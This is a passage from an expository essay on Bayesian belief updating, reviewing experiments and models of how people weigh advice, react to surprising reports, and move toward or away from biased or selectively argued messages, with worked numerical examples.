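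Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, presented 19 people with a brief flash, a tone or both, each at one of five positions from left to right. They pressed buttons to report where they had seen the flash and heard the tone. The model has four parameters: the visual noise, the auditory noise, the strength of a tendency to perceive things straight ahead, and the prior probability that the flash and tone had a common cause.

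With those four parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. A model that always fuses the two senses, as the linear rule does, explained only 56%. The flash had less influence on the perceived location of the tone as the two moved apart. The best-fitting prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28, so people combined the flash and the tone less than they would have if they were certain of one.

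Körding and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to the same responses it was meant to explain, though four parameters give it little freedom to fit 250 data points. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, provide more direct evidence. They asked people on each trial what they thought had caused the stimuli, and these judgements influenced how far the flash shifted where people heard the tone. The common-cause prior also seems to respond to experience. In *Repeated exposure to either consistently spatiotemporally congruent or consistently incongruent audiovisual stimuli*, people's estimated prior changed after a long run of matching or mismatching pairs.

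### How people respond to distant advice

Experiments on advice use a similar design with numerical estimates. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then makes a final one. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance from their first estimate to the other person's that they move, which is the same f that Chambers and Healy use.

In the second of three studies in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 48 students estimated the dates of 24 historical events and earned a bonus for accuracy. A computer then showed them other students' real estimates, chosen to be near their own, at an intermediate distance or far away (24, 50 and 94 years on average). The more knowledgeable half of the students gave near, intermediate and far advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline.

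The difference between the two groups fits a Bayesian account, in which distance matters relative to the person's own uncertainty. The more knowledgeable students' first estimates were off by 35 years on average, so the far advice differed from their estimates by 2.6 times their typical error. The other students were off by 64 years, so the ratio was only 1.5. In a third study, with 76 people, Yaniv created the advice by shifting each person's estimate by up to 75 years in either direction. The weights fell in both groups, from 0.31 to 0.23 and from 0.38 to 0.30.

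Ravazzolo and Røisland (2011), in *Why do people place lower weight on advice far from their own initial opinion?*, show that doing so can be rational if people are unsure how competent the adviser is. According to the 2010 working paper, the result depends on people knowing more about their own competence than about the adviser's. For example, if your own error variance is 1 and the adviser's is equally likely to be 1 or 4, advice far from your estimate suggests that the adviser's is 4. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the advice should be 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.29 at a distance of 3 and 0.20 at a distance of 6.

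If you were as unsure of your own competence as of the adviser's, a large disagreement would give you as much reason to doubt yourself as to doubt the adviser. Your error and the adviser's would have the same distribution, so by symmetry you should move halfway towards the adviser's report, however far it is from your first opinion.

### Do the shifts level off, vanish or keep growing?

The shift can grow even as the weight falls. In the example with the uncertain adviser, the weight nearly halves between distances of 1 and 6, but the shift grows from 0.37 to 1.21. The same happens in Yaniv's third study, where multiplying the more knowledgeable group's weights by the distances gives shifts of roughly 5, 12 and 17 years. These people moved further in response to more distant advice, so they showed neither bounded confidence nor, over this range, a bounded shift.

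*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments with 344 people on how far people shift their estimates as advice gets further from their first opinion. The participants estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods, or dates in German history. A computer generated the advice by altering each person's first estimate, in most of the experiments by 5% to 75% or by 5% to 150%. The average shift grew with distance in all six experiments, though more slowly at large distances in the sixth.

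This counts against the sharp collapse in the table above, at least for ordinary factual questions and plausible advisers. It doesn't rule out the mixture model, because Schultze and colleagues did not measure how wide people's priors were. If someone's uncertainty about a distance is around half of their estimate, advice 150% higher is only three scales away, where the shift in the worked example is still close to its peak. Schultze and colleagues accept that more extreme advice might have produced a decline, and they cite older experiments on attitude change in which moderately different messages had the largest effect.

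People do seem to reject outliers when they can compare several opinions. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found that people discount an extreme opinion in a small set. Schultze and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky in which people apparently ignored the opinions furthest from their own and averaged the rest. This resembles O'Hagan's result that a Bayesian who assumes heavy-tailed noise can disregard an outlier once enough other observations agree. A person with only one adviser has no such agreement to rely on.

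None of these models fits the data when the advice is close to people's own estimates. In the first experiment, people left their estimates unchanged in about 80% of cases when the advice differed by only 5%. The average weight on the advice then rose with distance, peaked when the advice was about 64% away, and declined slightly, though the decline was not statistically significant in the pooled data. The Bayesian models with single-peaked distributions predict a nearly constant weight for nearby advice, so they need a further assumption to explain the rise. Perhaps people do not bother with small corrections. Someone who has guessed 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 may see no point in changing the answer to 1,025.

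The confidence ratings are more encouraging for the mixture model. The linear rule predicts that advice raises confidence by the same amount however far it is from a person's first opinion. Schultze and colleagues found that confidence rose most after nearby advice, and in the first experiment the gain disappeared once the advice was 35–40% away. The mixture model also predicts that nearby advice raises confidence and distant advice does not. But it predicts a *loss* of confidence at intermediate distances, which the average ratings did not clearly show.

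Average weights also don't show how individuals respond. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the individual weights were at most about 0.3, 22% were about 0.7 or higher, and 20% were in between. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments in which people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases. A Bayesian who reports the posterior mean would compromise far more often. The perceptual data look more Bayesian in this respect, because the distribution of responses usually had a single peak that moved with the other stimulus. That should happen if people weigh both hypotheses on every trial instead of picking one.

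### An adviser as accurate as oneself

The low overall weight people give to advice is harder to defend than the way that weight changes with distance. In Yaniv's first study, 30 students received advice drawn at random from other students' answers. The advice was slightly more accurate than their own answers, with an average error of 50 years against 56, but they gave it an average weight of only 0.27. For 28 of the 30, the average weight was below one half.

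For an adviser who is as accurate as the judge, one half is the standard answer. Bednarik and Schultze derive it for independent normal errors. A version of it holds for any distributions with finite variances. As an earlier section showed, a Bayesian's shift multiplied by x − m averages out to the prior variance, σ₀². The average of (x − m)² is σ₀² + σₙ². If the person's assumptions match the real frequencies, dividing one by the other gives the average weight, with each case counted in proportion to its squared distance:

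average weight = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₙ²)

This weight equals one half when the judge's and adviser's errors have equal variances, regardless of the shape of the tails or how unsure the judge is about the adviser's competence. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the covariance of their errors is subtracted once from the numerator and twice from the denominator, so the weight is still one half.

If an adviser who is as accurate as you on average should get less than half the weight when far away, they should therefore get more than half when close. Suppose your error variance is 1 and the adviser's is either 1/4 or 7/4, which averages 1. The right weight is then about 0.62 for very close advice and 0.37 at a distance of 5. Yaniv's participants gave even nearby advice less than half the weight. Ravazzolo and Røisland's explanation can therefore account for why the weight falls with distance,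 but it can explain the low weight on nearby advice only if people believe advisers are less accurate than themselves. The earlier example assumed this by setting the adviser's variance at 1 or 4.

Only a minority of people in any group are right to believe this. The less accurate half of Yaniv's first group had an average error of 66 years, so if errors were independent and of similar shape, they should have given the advice a weight of about 0.64, but they gave it 0.33. Some of them may have been unlucky in their first guesses, and nobody told them how accurate they or the advisers were. The mistake also made little difference to accuracy. Yaniv calculated that the best weight in hindsight averaged 0.44, but that raising everyone's weights by the missing 0.17 would have reduced the remaining error by only 3–6%.

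People stick to their first opinion somewhat less when they are told that an adviser is good. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. They clearly respond to competence, as a Bayesian would, but even advisers presented as good received slightly less than the 50% weight due to an equal.

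*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stick to their first opinion because they don't know how accurate they and their advisers are. Across two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each person completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. Five of the advisers matched the person's own accuracy, and one of these, the "alter ego", also matched their confidence and how well that confidence tracked their accuracy. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, and in the second experiment they also received descriptions of the adviser's abilities and their own.

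Zonca and colleagues compared each final answer with the best Bayesian answer given everything the participant could know at that moment. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which generally improved their accuracy. Yet they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, even in the second experiment, and they lost the most with the better advisers. Doubt about an adviser's competence is a poor explanation when the experimenter has stated how competent the adviser is and the participant has seen this confirmed.

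A general reluctance to learn does not explain the low weights either. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people revising probability estimates sometimes underweight new information and sometimes overweight it, but people given advice consistently favour their own opinion. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. People can use those reasons to judge how reliable their estimate is. But the estimate already reflects them, so treating them as further grounds for keeping it counts the same evidence twice.

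A remaining defence is that people are generally wary of advisers, and stay wary in the laboratory. The simulations in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggest that evolution could produce such wariness as a "hyper-prior", an expectation that experience within a single situation does not change. This wariness may help people outside the laboratory, where advisers can be careless or self-interested. But it is a misspecified model for an artificial adviser of known accuracy, and the person holding it will keep discounting good advice however often the adviser is right.

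## Jumping to the signal when news is surprising

A Bayesian who trusts the source of a surprising report but doubts their first opinion should move almost all the way to the report, whereas one who doubts the source stays near their first opinion. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, except that the doubt is about the prior in the first and the noise in the second.

### A prior that leaves room for surprises

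Suppose an analyst is estimating a company's sales growth, with the usual rate set to 0. In nine years out of ten, true growth is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In the remaining one, something exceptional happens, such as a merger or a lost licence, and the standard deviation is 10. The analyst then reads a preliminary report whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

In an ordinary year the analyst should move halfway to the report, and in an exceptional year 100/101 of the way. They don't know which kind of year it is, so they use the report to work out the probability of each and average the two answers using those probabilities as weights.

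| Report | Shift under the linear rule for an ordinary year | Probability that the year was exceptional | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.99 | 5.91 |
| 10 | 5 | nearly 1 | 9.90 |

A report of 6 is about 950 times as probable in an exceptional year as in an ordinary one, which easily outweighs the initial odds of nine to one against. The surprising report is believable because the analyst's prior has a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

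A shift of 5.91 is almost twice the 3 that the linear rule gives, but it is the correct posterior mean if one year in ten really is exceptional. In that case, an analyst who shifted by only 3 would underreact by 2.91.

The jump is a mistake if the analyst misjudges how often exceptional years occur. If only one year in a thousand is exceptional, the correct shift after a report of 6 is about 4.4, and an analyst who assumes one in ten overshoots the correct posterior by 1.5. So whether a large shift is justified depends on how often extreme cases occur, which we can sometimes look up.

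### Do people expect the right extremes?

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict a final total from a partial one, such as the total takings of a film that has made $10 million so far, or the full reign of a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years. They compared the answers with Bayesian predictions based on public records, including the takings of 5,302 films and the reigns of 126 pharaohs.

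Their likelihood assumes that we are equally likely to come across the film or the pharaoh at any point, so if the final total is T, the probability density of finding it at t is 1/T for any t up to T. The prediction is the median of the posterior, the value that the total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

Film takings roughly follow a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution whose density is proportional to T^−γ. Multiplying by 1/T gives a posterior proportional to T^−(γ+1) for totals above t. The probability that the total exceeds T is then (t/T)^γ, which equals one half when

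T = 2^(1/γ) × t

For films the multiplier is about 1.5. A film that has earned $6 million so far should end up earning about $9 million, and one that has earned $40 million should end up earning about $60 million. Most films earn modest amounts, but this doesn't pull the prediction for a blockbuster back towards the typical film.

Life spans are roughly normal, with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16, so the best prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75. Multiplying current age by 1.5 here would give a predicted life span of 15 years for a girl of 10 and 112 years for a man of 75.

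The students' median answers followed the appropriate curve in each case. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish these answers from the optimal predictions for life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives. They fitted no parameters to the answers in these cases, so the match is much better evidence than a good fit with a prior chosen afterwards. They had no agreed distribution for time spent on hold to a box office, so they inferred one from the answers, which makes the close match there weak evidence.

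The students overestimated how long pharaohs would reign. Given the actual distribution of reigns, the best prediction is that a pharaoh will rule for about 6.5 more years, however long he has already ruled. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh ruled, the median answer was 30 years, which implies adding about 12.4 years instead. For a pharaoh 11 years into his reign, that gives a total of about 23 years rather than 17 or 18. Predictions from this mistaken prior closely matched those of the original students, who were reasoning sensibly from a false belief about how long pharaohs ruled.

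However, these are medians across many people, and each student answered only one question about each subject. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a paper also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, ask whether the accuracy comes from individuals or from combining their answers. A crowd could produce an accurate median even if each member remembered only a few films. The questions also involved no unreliable source, so they test whether people know which quantities have heavy tails, not how much people revise their beliefs after a surprising report.

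### When the truth keeps moving

So far, we have assumed that the truth stays fixed as reports come in. But a company's prospects or a politician's popularity can change between reports, making older reports outdated. A Bayesian who knows this keeps giving substantial weight to new reports indefinitely.

The standard way to update beliefs about a gradually changing truth is the *Kalman filter*, which engineers also use to track moving objects. Between reports, the truth drifts by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance σ_d². Each report equals the truth plus normal noise with variance σₙ², as before. Let v be the variance of the person's belief after the last report. The person then updates in four steps.

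1. Allow for the drift. The opinion m stays where it is, because the truth is as likely to have gone up as down, but the variance rises to V = v + σ_d².
2. Work out the fraction to move, w = V / (V + σₙ²).
3. Move the opinion to m + w(x − m).
4. Reduce the variance to v = (1 − w)V, and wait for the next report.

Steps 2 to 4 are the normal case from the start of the report, and only step 1 is new. Without drift, each report makes the person surer, so the next one moves their belief less. With a starting variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the belief moves 0.80, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24 of the way toward the first four reports, and 0.05 of the way toward the twentieth.

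Now let the truth drift with a variance of 1/2 between reports. The first fraction is still 0.80, but the next three are 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, and it stays at 0.50 from then on. To find the resting point, require that the variance lost to each report equals the variance gained from drift. Substituting step 4 into step 1 gives

V² − σ_d²V − σ_d²σₙ² = 0

With σ_d² = 1/2 and σₙ² = 1, the positive solution is V = 1, so w = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fraction w can never fall to zero because V is always at least σ_d², which in this example keeps w at or above 1/3.

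An observer who believes the truth is fixed will think this person overreacts badly. After twenty reports, the person still moves halfway to the latest one, while the observer would move a twentieth of the way. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree only about whether the truth changes.

But the Kalman filter is linear, so it explains why someone stays responsive to news but not why they respond more strongly to a surprise. The stronger response requires the truth to change abruptly.

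### Lasting changes and one-off oddities

Suppose a number between 0 and 300 stays fixed for a while and then, at an unpredictable moment, jumps to a new random value. Psychologists call the jump a *change-point*. A person sees noisy reports of the number and must decide after each surprising report whether the number has jumped.

*Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* sets out a convenient approximation to the Bayesian answer:

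fraction moved = c + (1 − c)τ

Here c is the probability that a jump has just happened, and τ is the fraction the person would move if they knew there had been no jump. We calculate c with Bayes' rule by comparing the report's probability after a jump, when every value in the range is equally likely, with its probability if nothing has changed.

Suppose jumps have a probability of 4%, the noise has a standard deviation of 15, and the person has seen nine reports since the last jump. Then τ is 1/10. If the next report is 15 away from their opinion, c is below 1% and they move 11% of the way toward it. They move 32% of the way if the report is 45 away, and 89% if it is 60 away. Making the report four times as distant therefore increases the shift from less than 2 to about 54.

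A surprising report can also be a one-off oddity, such as a misprint, which the person should mostly ignore. How far the report is from what the person expected doesn't alone show which has happened. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) tested whether people make this distinction. Participants in a video game placed a shield on a circle to block shots from a cannon at its centre. They first practised with the cannon visible and then had to infer its aim from where the shots landed.

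In the change-point condition, the cannon kept the same aim for a while and was then re-aimed at random, so after a shot far from the earlier ones, the next shots would probably land near the new spot. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slowly and an occasional ball could land anywhere on the circle, so a shot like that was almost no help in predicting the next one.

After surprising shots, people moved the shield a larger fraction of the way in the change-point condition and a smaller fraction in the oddball condition. Averaged over both conditions, surprise had no reliable effect (regression coefficient 0.03), but the difference between the conditions was large (0.71). Electrical scalp recordings fit this interpretation. A brain response called the P300 was larger after both kinds of surprise, but a larger P300 predicted more movement in the change-point condition and less in the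 oddball condition.

No rule based only on the distance between the opinion and the signal can reproduce this result, since the same distance goes with a large shift in one condition and a small one in the other. The experimenters also fixed the right assumptions in advance, so they could not have chosen them to fit the answers. This is some of the best evidence that sensible beliefs about where surprises come from can lead people either to dismiss a report or to jump to it.

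People were less precise than the ideal, though. In a 2010 version of the task, Nassar and other colleagues asked 30 people to predict the next number in a series with occasional jumps. On average, some people moved their predictions only 7% of the way toward each new number, while others moved up to 71%. Judging by the model that best fitted their answers, they tended to expect jumps far more often than the actual rate of about 4%. They also distinguished too little between small and large surprises, so they moved less than the ideal after a real jump.

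*Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes a similar tendency in other experiments, where people assumed by default that their environment changes abruptly, even when it was stable. People who assume this overreact relative to the correct posterior because their model of the task is wrong. The assumption may still be reasonable at the start of an experiment, since most things outside a laboratory do change, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the environment stays stable.

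### What forecasters' errors can reveal

In a laboratory the experimenter knows how the numbers arise. Nobody knows this for inflation or company sales, and as Ba and colleagues point out, economists cannot calculate the correct posterior from such data. They look instead for predictable errors, by estimating

actual value − new forecast = a + β × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left-hand side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the revision. Forecasters know their own revisions, so if upward revisions regularly turned out to be too large, a forecaster could have made them smaller. So β should be zero for a forecaster whose assumptions match the real frequencies. A negative β means overreaction relative to the correct posterior, and a positive β means underreaction.

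In the simple normal example, the correct fraction to move is 1/2. If a forecaster moves a fraction w instead, β equals (1/2)/w − 1, so β is −0.375 for someone who moves 80% of the way and +1.5 for someone who moves 20%.

Bordalo and colleagues report in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus, the average of their forecasts, underreacts. Averaging can produce this difference. Suppose many forecasters start at 0 and each receives a private report with independent noise. The noise cancels in the average, so if the truth is θ, the consensus moves to wθ and misses by (1 − w)θ. Its β is therefore (1 − w)/w, which is positive whenever w is below one. With w at 80%, β is −0.375 for each individual and +0.25 for the consensus. An underreacting consensus is not evidence that any individual forecaster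 underreacts, because the consensus would have a β of +1 even if every forecaster moved exactly the correct half of the way.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the individual overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. In this theory, forecasters distort Bayes' rule. But a Bayesian who overestimates how precise their information is would also have a negative β, so we can't tell from the sign of β whether forecasters are using the wrong rule or applying Bayes' rule to a wrong assumption.

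The economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson offer another defense of the forecasters by showing that Bayesian learning can reproduce such anomalies if forecasters have to learn the process behind the data as they go. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) cites them for the point that a series is hard to learn about when it mixes short-lived and lasting shocks.

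If interest rates fall for thirty years and forecasters began with good reasons to expect a return to the old average, their forecasts will repeatedly be too high. They will give up the old average only slowly, because thirty years contain very few examples of a slow movement. A statistician with the whole series can easily find a pattern in the errors, but the forecasters could not have used it because most of the data that reveal it did not exist yet. Bayes' rule guarantees only that errors are unpredictable on average over all the histories the forecaster thought possible, whereas the test assumes that β should be zero in the period studied.

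This defence is reasonable when forecasters face a slow process with a short record, but weaker when they make the same sort of forecast for thousands of companies.

### Extreme sales figures

de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, study exactly that sort of forecast, using about 122,000 observations of company sales growth between 2000 and 2023. In the middle 80% of revisions, β is positive, so analysts had underreacted. In the top and bottom tenths it is negative, so they had overreacted. The same pattern appears in individual analysts' forecasts, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

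De Silva and colleagues explain it by splitting growth into a lasting part with normal shocks and a temporary part with heavy tails. A company whose sales suddenly double has more likely made a one-off deal than entered a permanent boom. Extreme sales figures are mostly like the oddballs in the cannon game.

The best forecast then has a convenient form. If h(g) is the density of observed growth rates, ρ is the persistence of the lasting part and σ² its variance, then

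best forecast of next year's growth = −ρσ² × slope of log h(g)

with growth measured from its average. In the middle, h is close to normal, so the slope of its logarithm is proportional to g and the best forecast is linear. In the tails h follows a power law, the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/g, and the best forecast returns towards the average. The real figures behave this way, since companies with extreme growth in one year tend to fall back in the next.

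A forecaster who ignores the heavy tails and uses the Kalman filter will make both of the analysts' errors, moving too little after ordinary news and too far after extreme news. The table at the start of this section made the company exceptional one time in ten. If the source is exceptional instead, with the same numbers, the truth has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 100 in the tenth. The noise variance averages 10.9, so the Kalman filter, which is the best linear rule, moves 1/11.9, or about 8%, of the way to every report. It shifts the estimate by 0.17 after a report of 2, when the correct shift is 0.96, and by 0.84 after a report of 10, when the correct shift is 0.10.

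If companies' *lasting* prospects had the heavy tails, the errors would reverse. In the analyst's original example, the best linear rule moves 92% of the way to every report, which is far too much for a report of 2 and slightly too little for a report of 10. The analysts' actual errors therefore suggest that they should have dismissed extreme figures rather than jumped to them. They overreacted relative to the correct posterior because they stayed too close to the linear rule.

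Chen and Zaman cite this research as an example of bounded confidence. That description fits the optimal forecasts, but the analysts' own forecasts flatten only partly. De Silva and colleagues model the analysts' forecasts as a mixture of the linear Kalman filter and the optimal forecast, with estimated weights of 0.29 and 0.71. With all the weight on the filter, the model gives errors of the right sign but the wrong size. The forecasts implied by the estimated mixture bend in the right direction, but for the most extreme news the optimal part fades while the linear part keeps growing. The estimate is indirect, because the data relate errors to revisions and don't show what news each analyst had received. In the earlier version, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues assumed that forecasters use a linear rule.

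An online experiment supports the role of heavy tails. De Silva and colleagues had 403 people make 40 forecasts each of a series whose heavy-tailed shocks the researchers had estimated from sales. β was +0.97 in the middle fifth of revisions and between −0.4 and −0.5 in both the top two-fifths and the bottom two-fifths. When the shocks were normal, β was about −0.4 throughout. Heavy tails therefore explain the change of sign, but not all of the overreaction. People overreacted even when there were no heavy tails to ignore, so they must also have misjudged something else, such as how long shocks last.

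Ignoring the tails makes forecasts only slightly less accurate. De Silva and colleagues estimate that using the Kalman filter instead of the optimal forecast raises the average squared error by 1.2%, and using the analysts' mixture raises it by 0.1%. Someone who has to learn the process from data also needs about 100 observations before the more complicated forecast starts to do better, which is a century of annual sales for a single company. A linear rule is therefore sensible for most purposes, even though the model is misspecified. It is less sensible for someone who specialises in companies with extraordinary results, but the analysts show little sign of learning this on the job, since their pattern of errors does not vary with experience.

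## When a Bayesian moves away from the message

In almost every example so far, the new opinion has ended up somewhere between the old opinion and the report. With no limits on the prior and the noise, it can end up anywhere, and Chambers and Healy prove this by showing how to construct such cases. Suppose a person's opinion is 0, they hear a report of 10, and we want their new opinion to be −2. Let the noise be either +12 or −12, with equal probability. The report then means that the truth is either −2 or 22. If the prior excludes 22, the person is certain of −2. The same method works for any report x and new opinion a, with noise of ±(x − a) and a prior that has the old opinion as its mean, allows a and excludes 2x − a.

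Hardly anyone deals with a source like that, so we need to know which more ordinary assumptions rule backfire out and which allow it.

### When backfire cannot happen

Chambers and Healy give two guarantees. The first is that opinions never move away from the signal if the prior is symmetric and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. To see why, set the prior mean to 0, let the signal be positive, and compare two possible true values, t and −t, where t is positive. The symmetric prior makes them equally probable before the signal arrives. The signal is closer to t, and single-peaked noise makes a small error at least as probable as a large one, so the signal is at least as probable under t as under −t. This is true of every such pair, so the posterior mean cannot be negative.

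The second guarantee rules out overshoot. It also requires the prior to have a single peak and the noise to be independent of the truth. The proof pairs errors instead of truths. Errors of e and −e are equally probable beforehand, and they imply truths of x − e and x + e. The first truth is closer to the prior opinion, so the second cannot be more probable under a single-peaked prior. The source's expected error, given the message, is therefore zero or positive. The new opinion is x minus that expected error, so it cannot exceed x.

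Heavy tails alone therefore never produce backfire. The normal, Laplace and Cauchy distributions are all symmetric with a single peak, so none of the nine pairings can produce it. Chambers and Healy assume finite means, which excludes the Cauchy, but the pairing argument requires only that the posterior have a mean, and it does in all nine cases.

If a reader assumes that a source's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a more extreme report can shift the reader's opinion less, but the opinion still moves in the report's direction. Suspecting that the source knows nothing cannot produce backfire either, because the new opinion is then a weighted average of the old opinion and the one the reader would have reached without that suspicion. Doubts about a source's accuracy can therefore shrink a shift almost to nothing, but a Bayesian needs some other assumption to reverse it.

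### Breaking the guarantees

In Chambers and Healy's simplest example of backfire, the prior is uniform between −2 and 2, and the noise is exactly +10 or −10. A signal of 9 means that the truth is −1 or 19. The prior excludes 19, so the opinion falls from 0 to −1. A clock that is exactly an hour fast or slow has the same effect. If you are sure that it is within 12 minutes of noon and the clock reads 12:54, the time must be 11:54, so a reading after noon correctly leads you to conclude that it is before noon.

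The noise here has two peaks, which violates the condition for the first guarantee. If the distributions of the truth and the noise are swapped, the second guarantee fails instead. When the truth is either −10 or 10 and the noise is uniform between −2 and 2, a signal of 9 can only come from a truth of 10, so the opinion moves to 10 and overshoots the signal by 1.

Backfire can also occur when the noise depends on the truth. In another of Chambers and Healy's examples, the prior is uniform between −11 and 11. If the truth is positive, the source's error is at most 1, but if it is negative, the error can be anything up to 11 in either direction. A company that publishes exact figures in good years and vague ones in bad years would be such a source. The errors average zero whether the truth is positive or negative, yet a report of 1 lowers the opinion from 0 to −7/8.

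The report has raised the person's probability that the truth is positive from 50% to 69%. But the truth averages only 1 if it is positive and −5 if it is negative. The report would therefore appear to have persuaded this person if a survey asked "Is it above zero?", but to have backfired if the survey asked for a best estimate.

Skewed priors produce a more everyday exception. Suppose train delays average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are very long. An app predicts a delay of 12 minutes, and its error is equally likely to be anything up to 10 minutes either way. The true delay must then be between 2 and 22 minutes, and shorter delays in that range are more probable, so the best estimate falls from 10 minutes to 8.9. The predicted delay was longer than average, but it ruled out delays over 22 minutes, which had been raising the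 average. Any prediction between 10 and about 13 minutes has this effect.

### A source that exaggerates

None of these examples has much to do with persuasion. When people move away from what a politician or a salesman tells them, a likelier reason is that they expect exaggeration. In the signal model x = θ + b + ε, the person believes that the bias b is positive. With a normal prior and normal noise, they subtract the bias and then apply the linear rule:

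opinion shift = w(x − b − m)

Let the prior opinion be 0, both variances 1 and the bias 5, as in Chen and Zaman's illustration. Then w is 1/2.

| Report | Report after subtracting the bias | New opinion | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −3 | Overshoot |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 | Backfire |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | Towards the report |
| 20 | 15 | 7.5 | Towards the report |

The person expected to hear about 5, since that is what this source would say if the truth were 0. A report of 2 is therefore disappointing, like a reference letter that describes a student as "competent". Someone who thought the source was unbiased would move up to 1 after the same report, so the two people's estimates would diverge.

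Backfire occurs for every report between m and m + b. It is strongest just above m, where the shift is close to −wb, or −2.5 in the example. A larger assumed bias makes it stronger, and a noisier source makes it weaker. The shapes of the distributions affect only its size, because subtracting a constant bias moves the whole shift curve sideways by b under any of the nine pairings. The first guarantee then applies to the corrected report, x − b, so the person always moves towards it or stays put.

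Backfire disappears for extreme reports because the Bayesian assumes the source exaggerates by a fixed amount. An exaggeration of 5 can account for all of a report of 2 but only a quarter of a report of 20. Chen and Zaman, who had an experiment on Twitter users in mind, conclude that more extreme news stories might not have backfired.

The first row of the table shows a less familiar consequence. When a source that normally exaggerates upwards reports −1, the person's estimate drops to −3, because the source's bias suggests that the true value is even lower than reported.

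A narrower range of reports backfires if the person is unsure whether the source exaggerates at all. Suppose they consider a bias of 0 and a bias of 5 equally likely. A report of 2 is fairly typical of an honest source, so the probability that the source is honest rises to 78% and the opinion rises by 0.44. A report of 3 is more typical of an exaggerator, so the probability of honesty falls to 22% and the opinion falls by 0.44. Reports above 5 raise the opinion again, so a test that used only mild and extreme reports would miss the backfire.

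In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) study a person who gives some probability to a source's own account of how it works and the rest to an alternative. They show that this person's updating depends on how rare a message is, as well as how strongly it favours one conclusion. For example, a tipster recommends an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. The listener gives an 80% probability to the tipster's published record being accurate. They give the other 20% to the possibility that someone is paying the tipster to get rid of bad assets, in which case the tipster recommends 10% of good assets and 40% of bad ones.

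If the tipster's published record shows recommendations for 70% of good assets and 30% of bad ones, a recommendation makes the listener 64% confident that the asset is good. If the published rates are 7% and 3%, the ratio is the same, but the listener's confidence falls to 42%. An honest tipster who recommends so few assets would probably not have recommended this one, so the listener's trust in the record drops from 80% to 44%. Confidence falls only if the listener suspects that the tipster favors bad assets, because a tipster who might be picking at random would still raise it slightly.

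### The best argument an advocate has

Advocates can mislead people without exaggerating, by choosing which true things to mention. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, compares two debating games. In the first, your opponent picks arguments at random from all those available, so any argument that favours a claim should raise your confidence in it. In the second, your opponent always gives their best argument. The others are then no stronger than the one you hear, so a mediocre argument for a claim should lower your confidence in it.

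The essay includes a worked example from an online chat. The quality of each argument for a claim is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. An advocate presents four arguments with qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all above both means.

Taken at face value, an argument of quality q is e^(2.5(q − 1)) times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the four ratios gives 2.34. But if these are the best four of N arguments, each of the other N − 4 must have a quality below 1.07. The chance of that is 54% for each argument if the claim is true and 73% if it is false, so every argument left unsaid multiplies the ratio by 0.54/0.73, or about 0.74:

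likelihood ratio = 2.34 × 0.74^(N − 4)

| Arguments the advocate had to choose from | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.34 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% |

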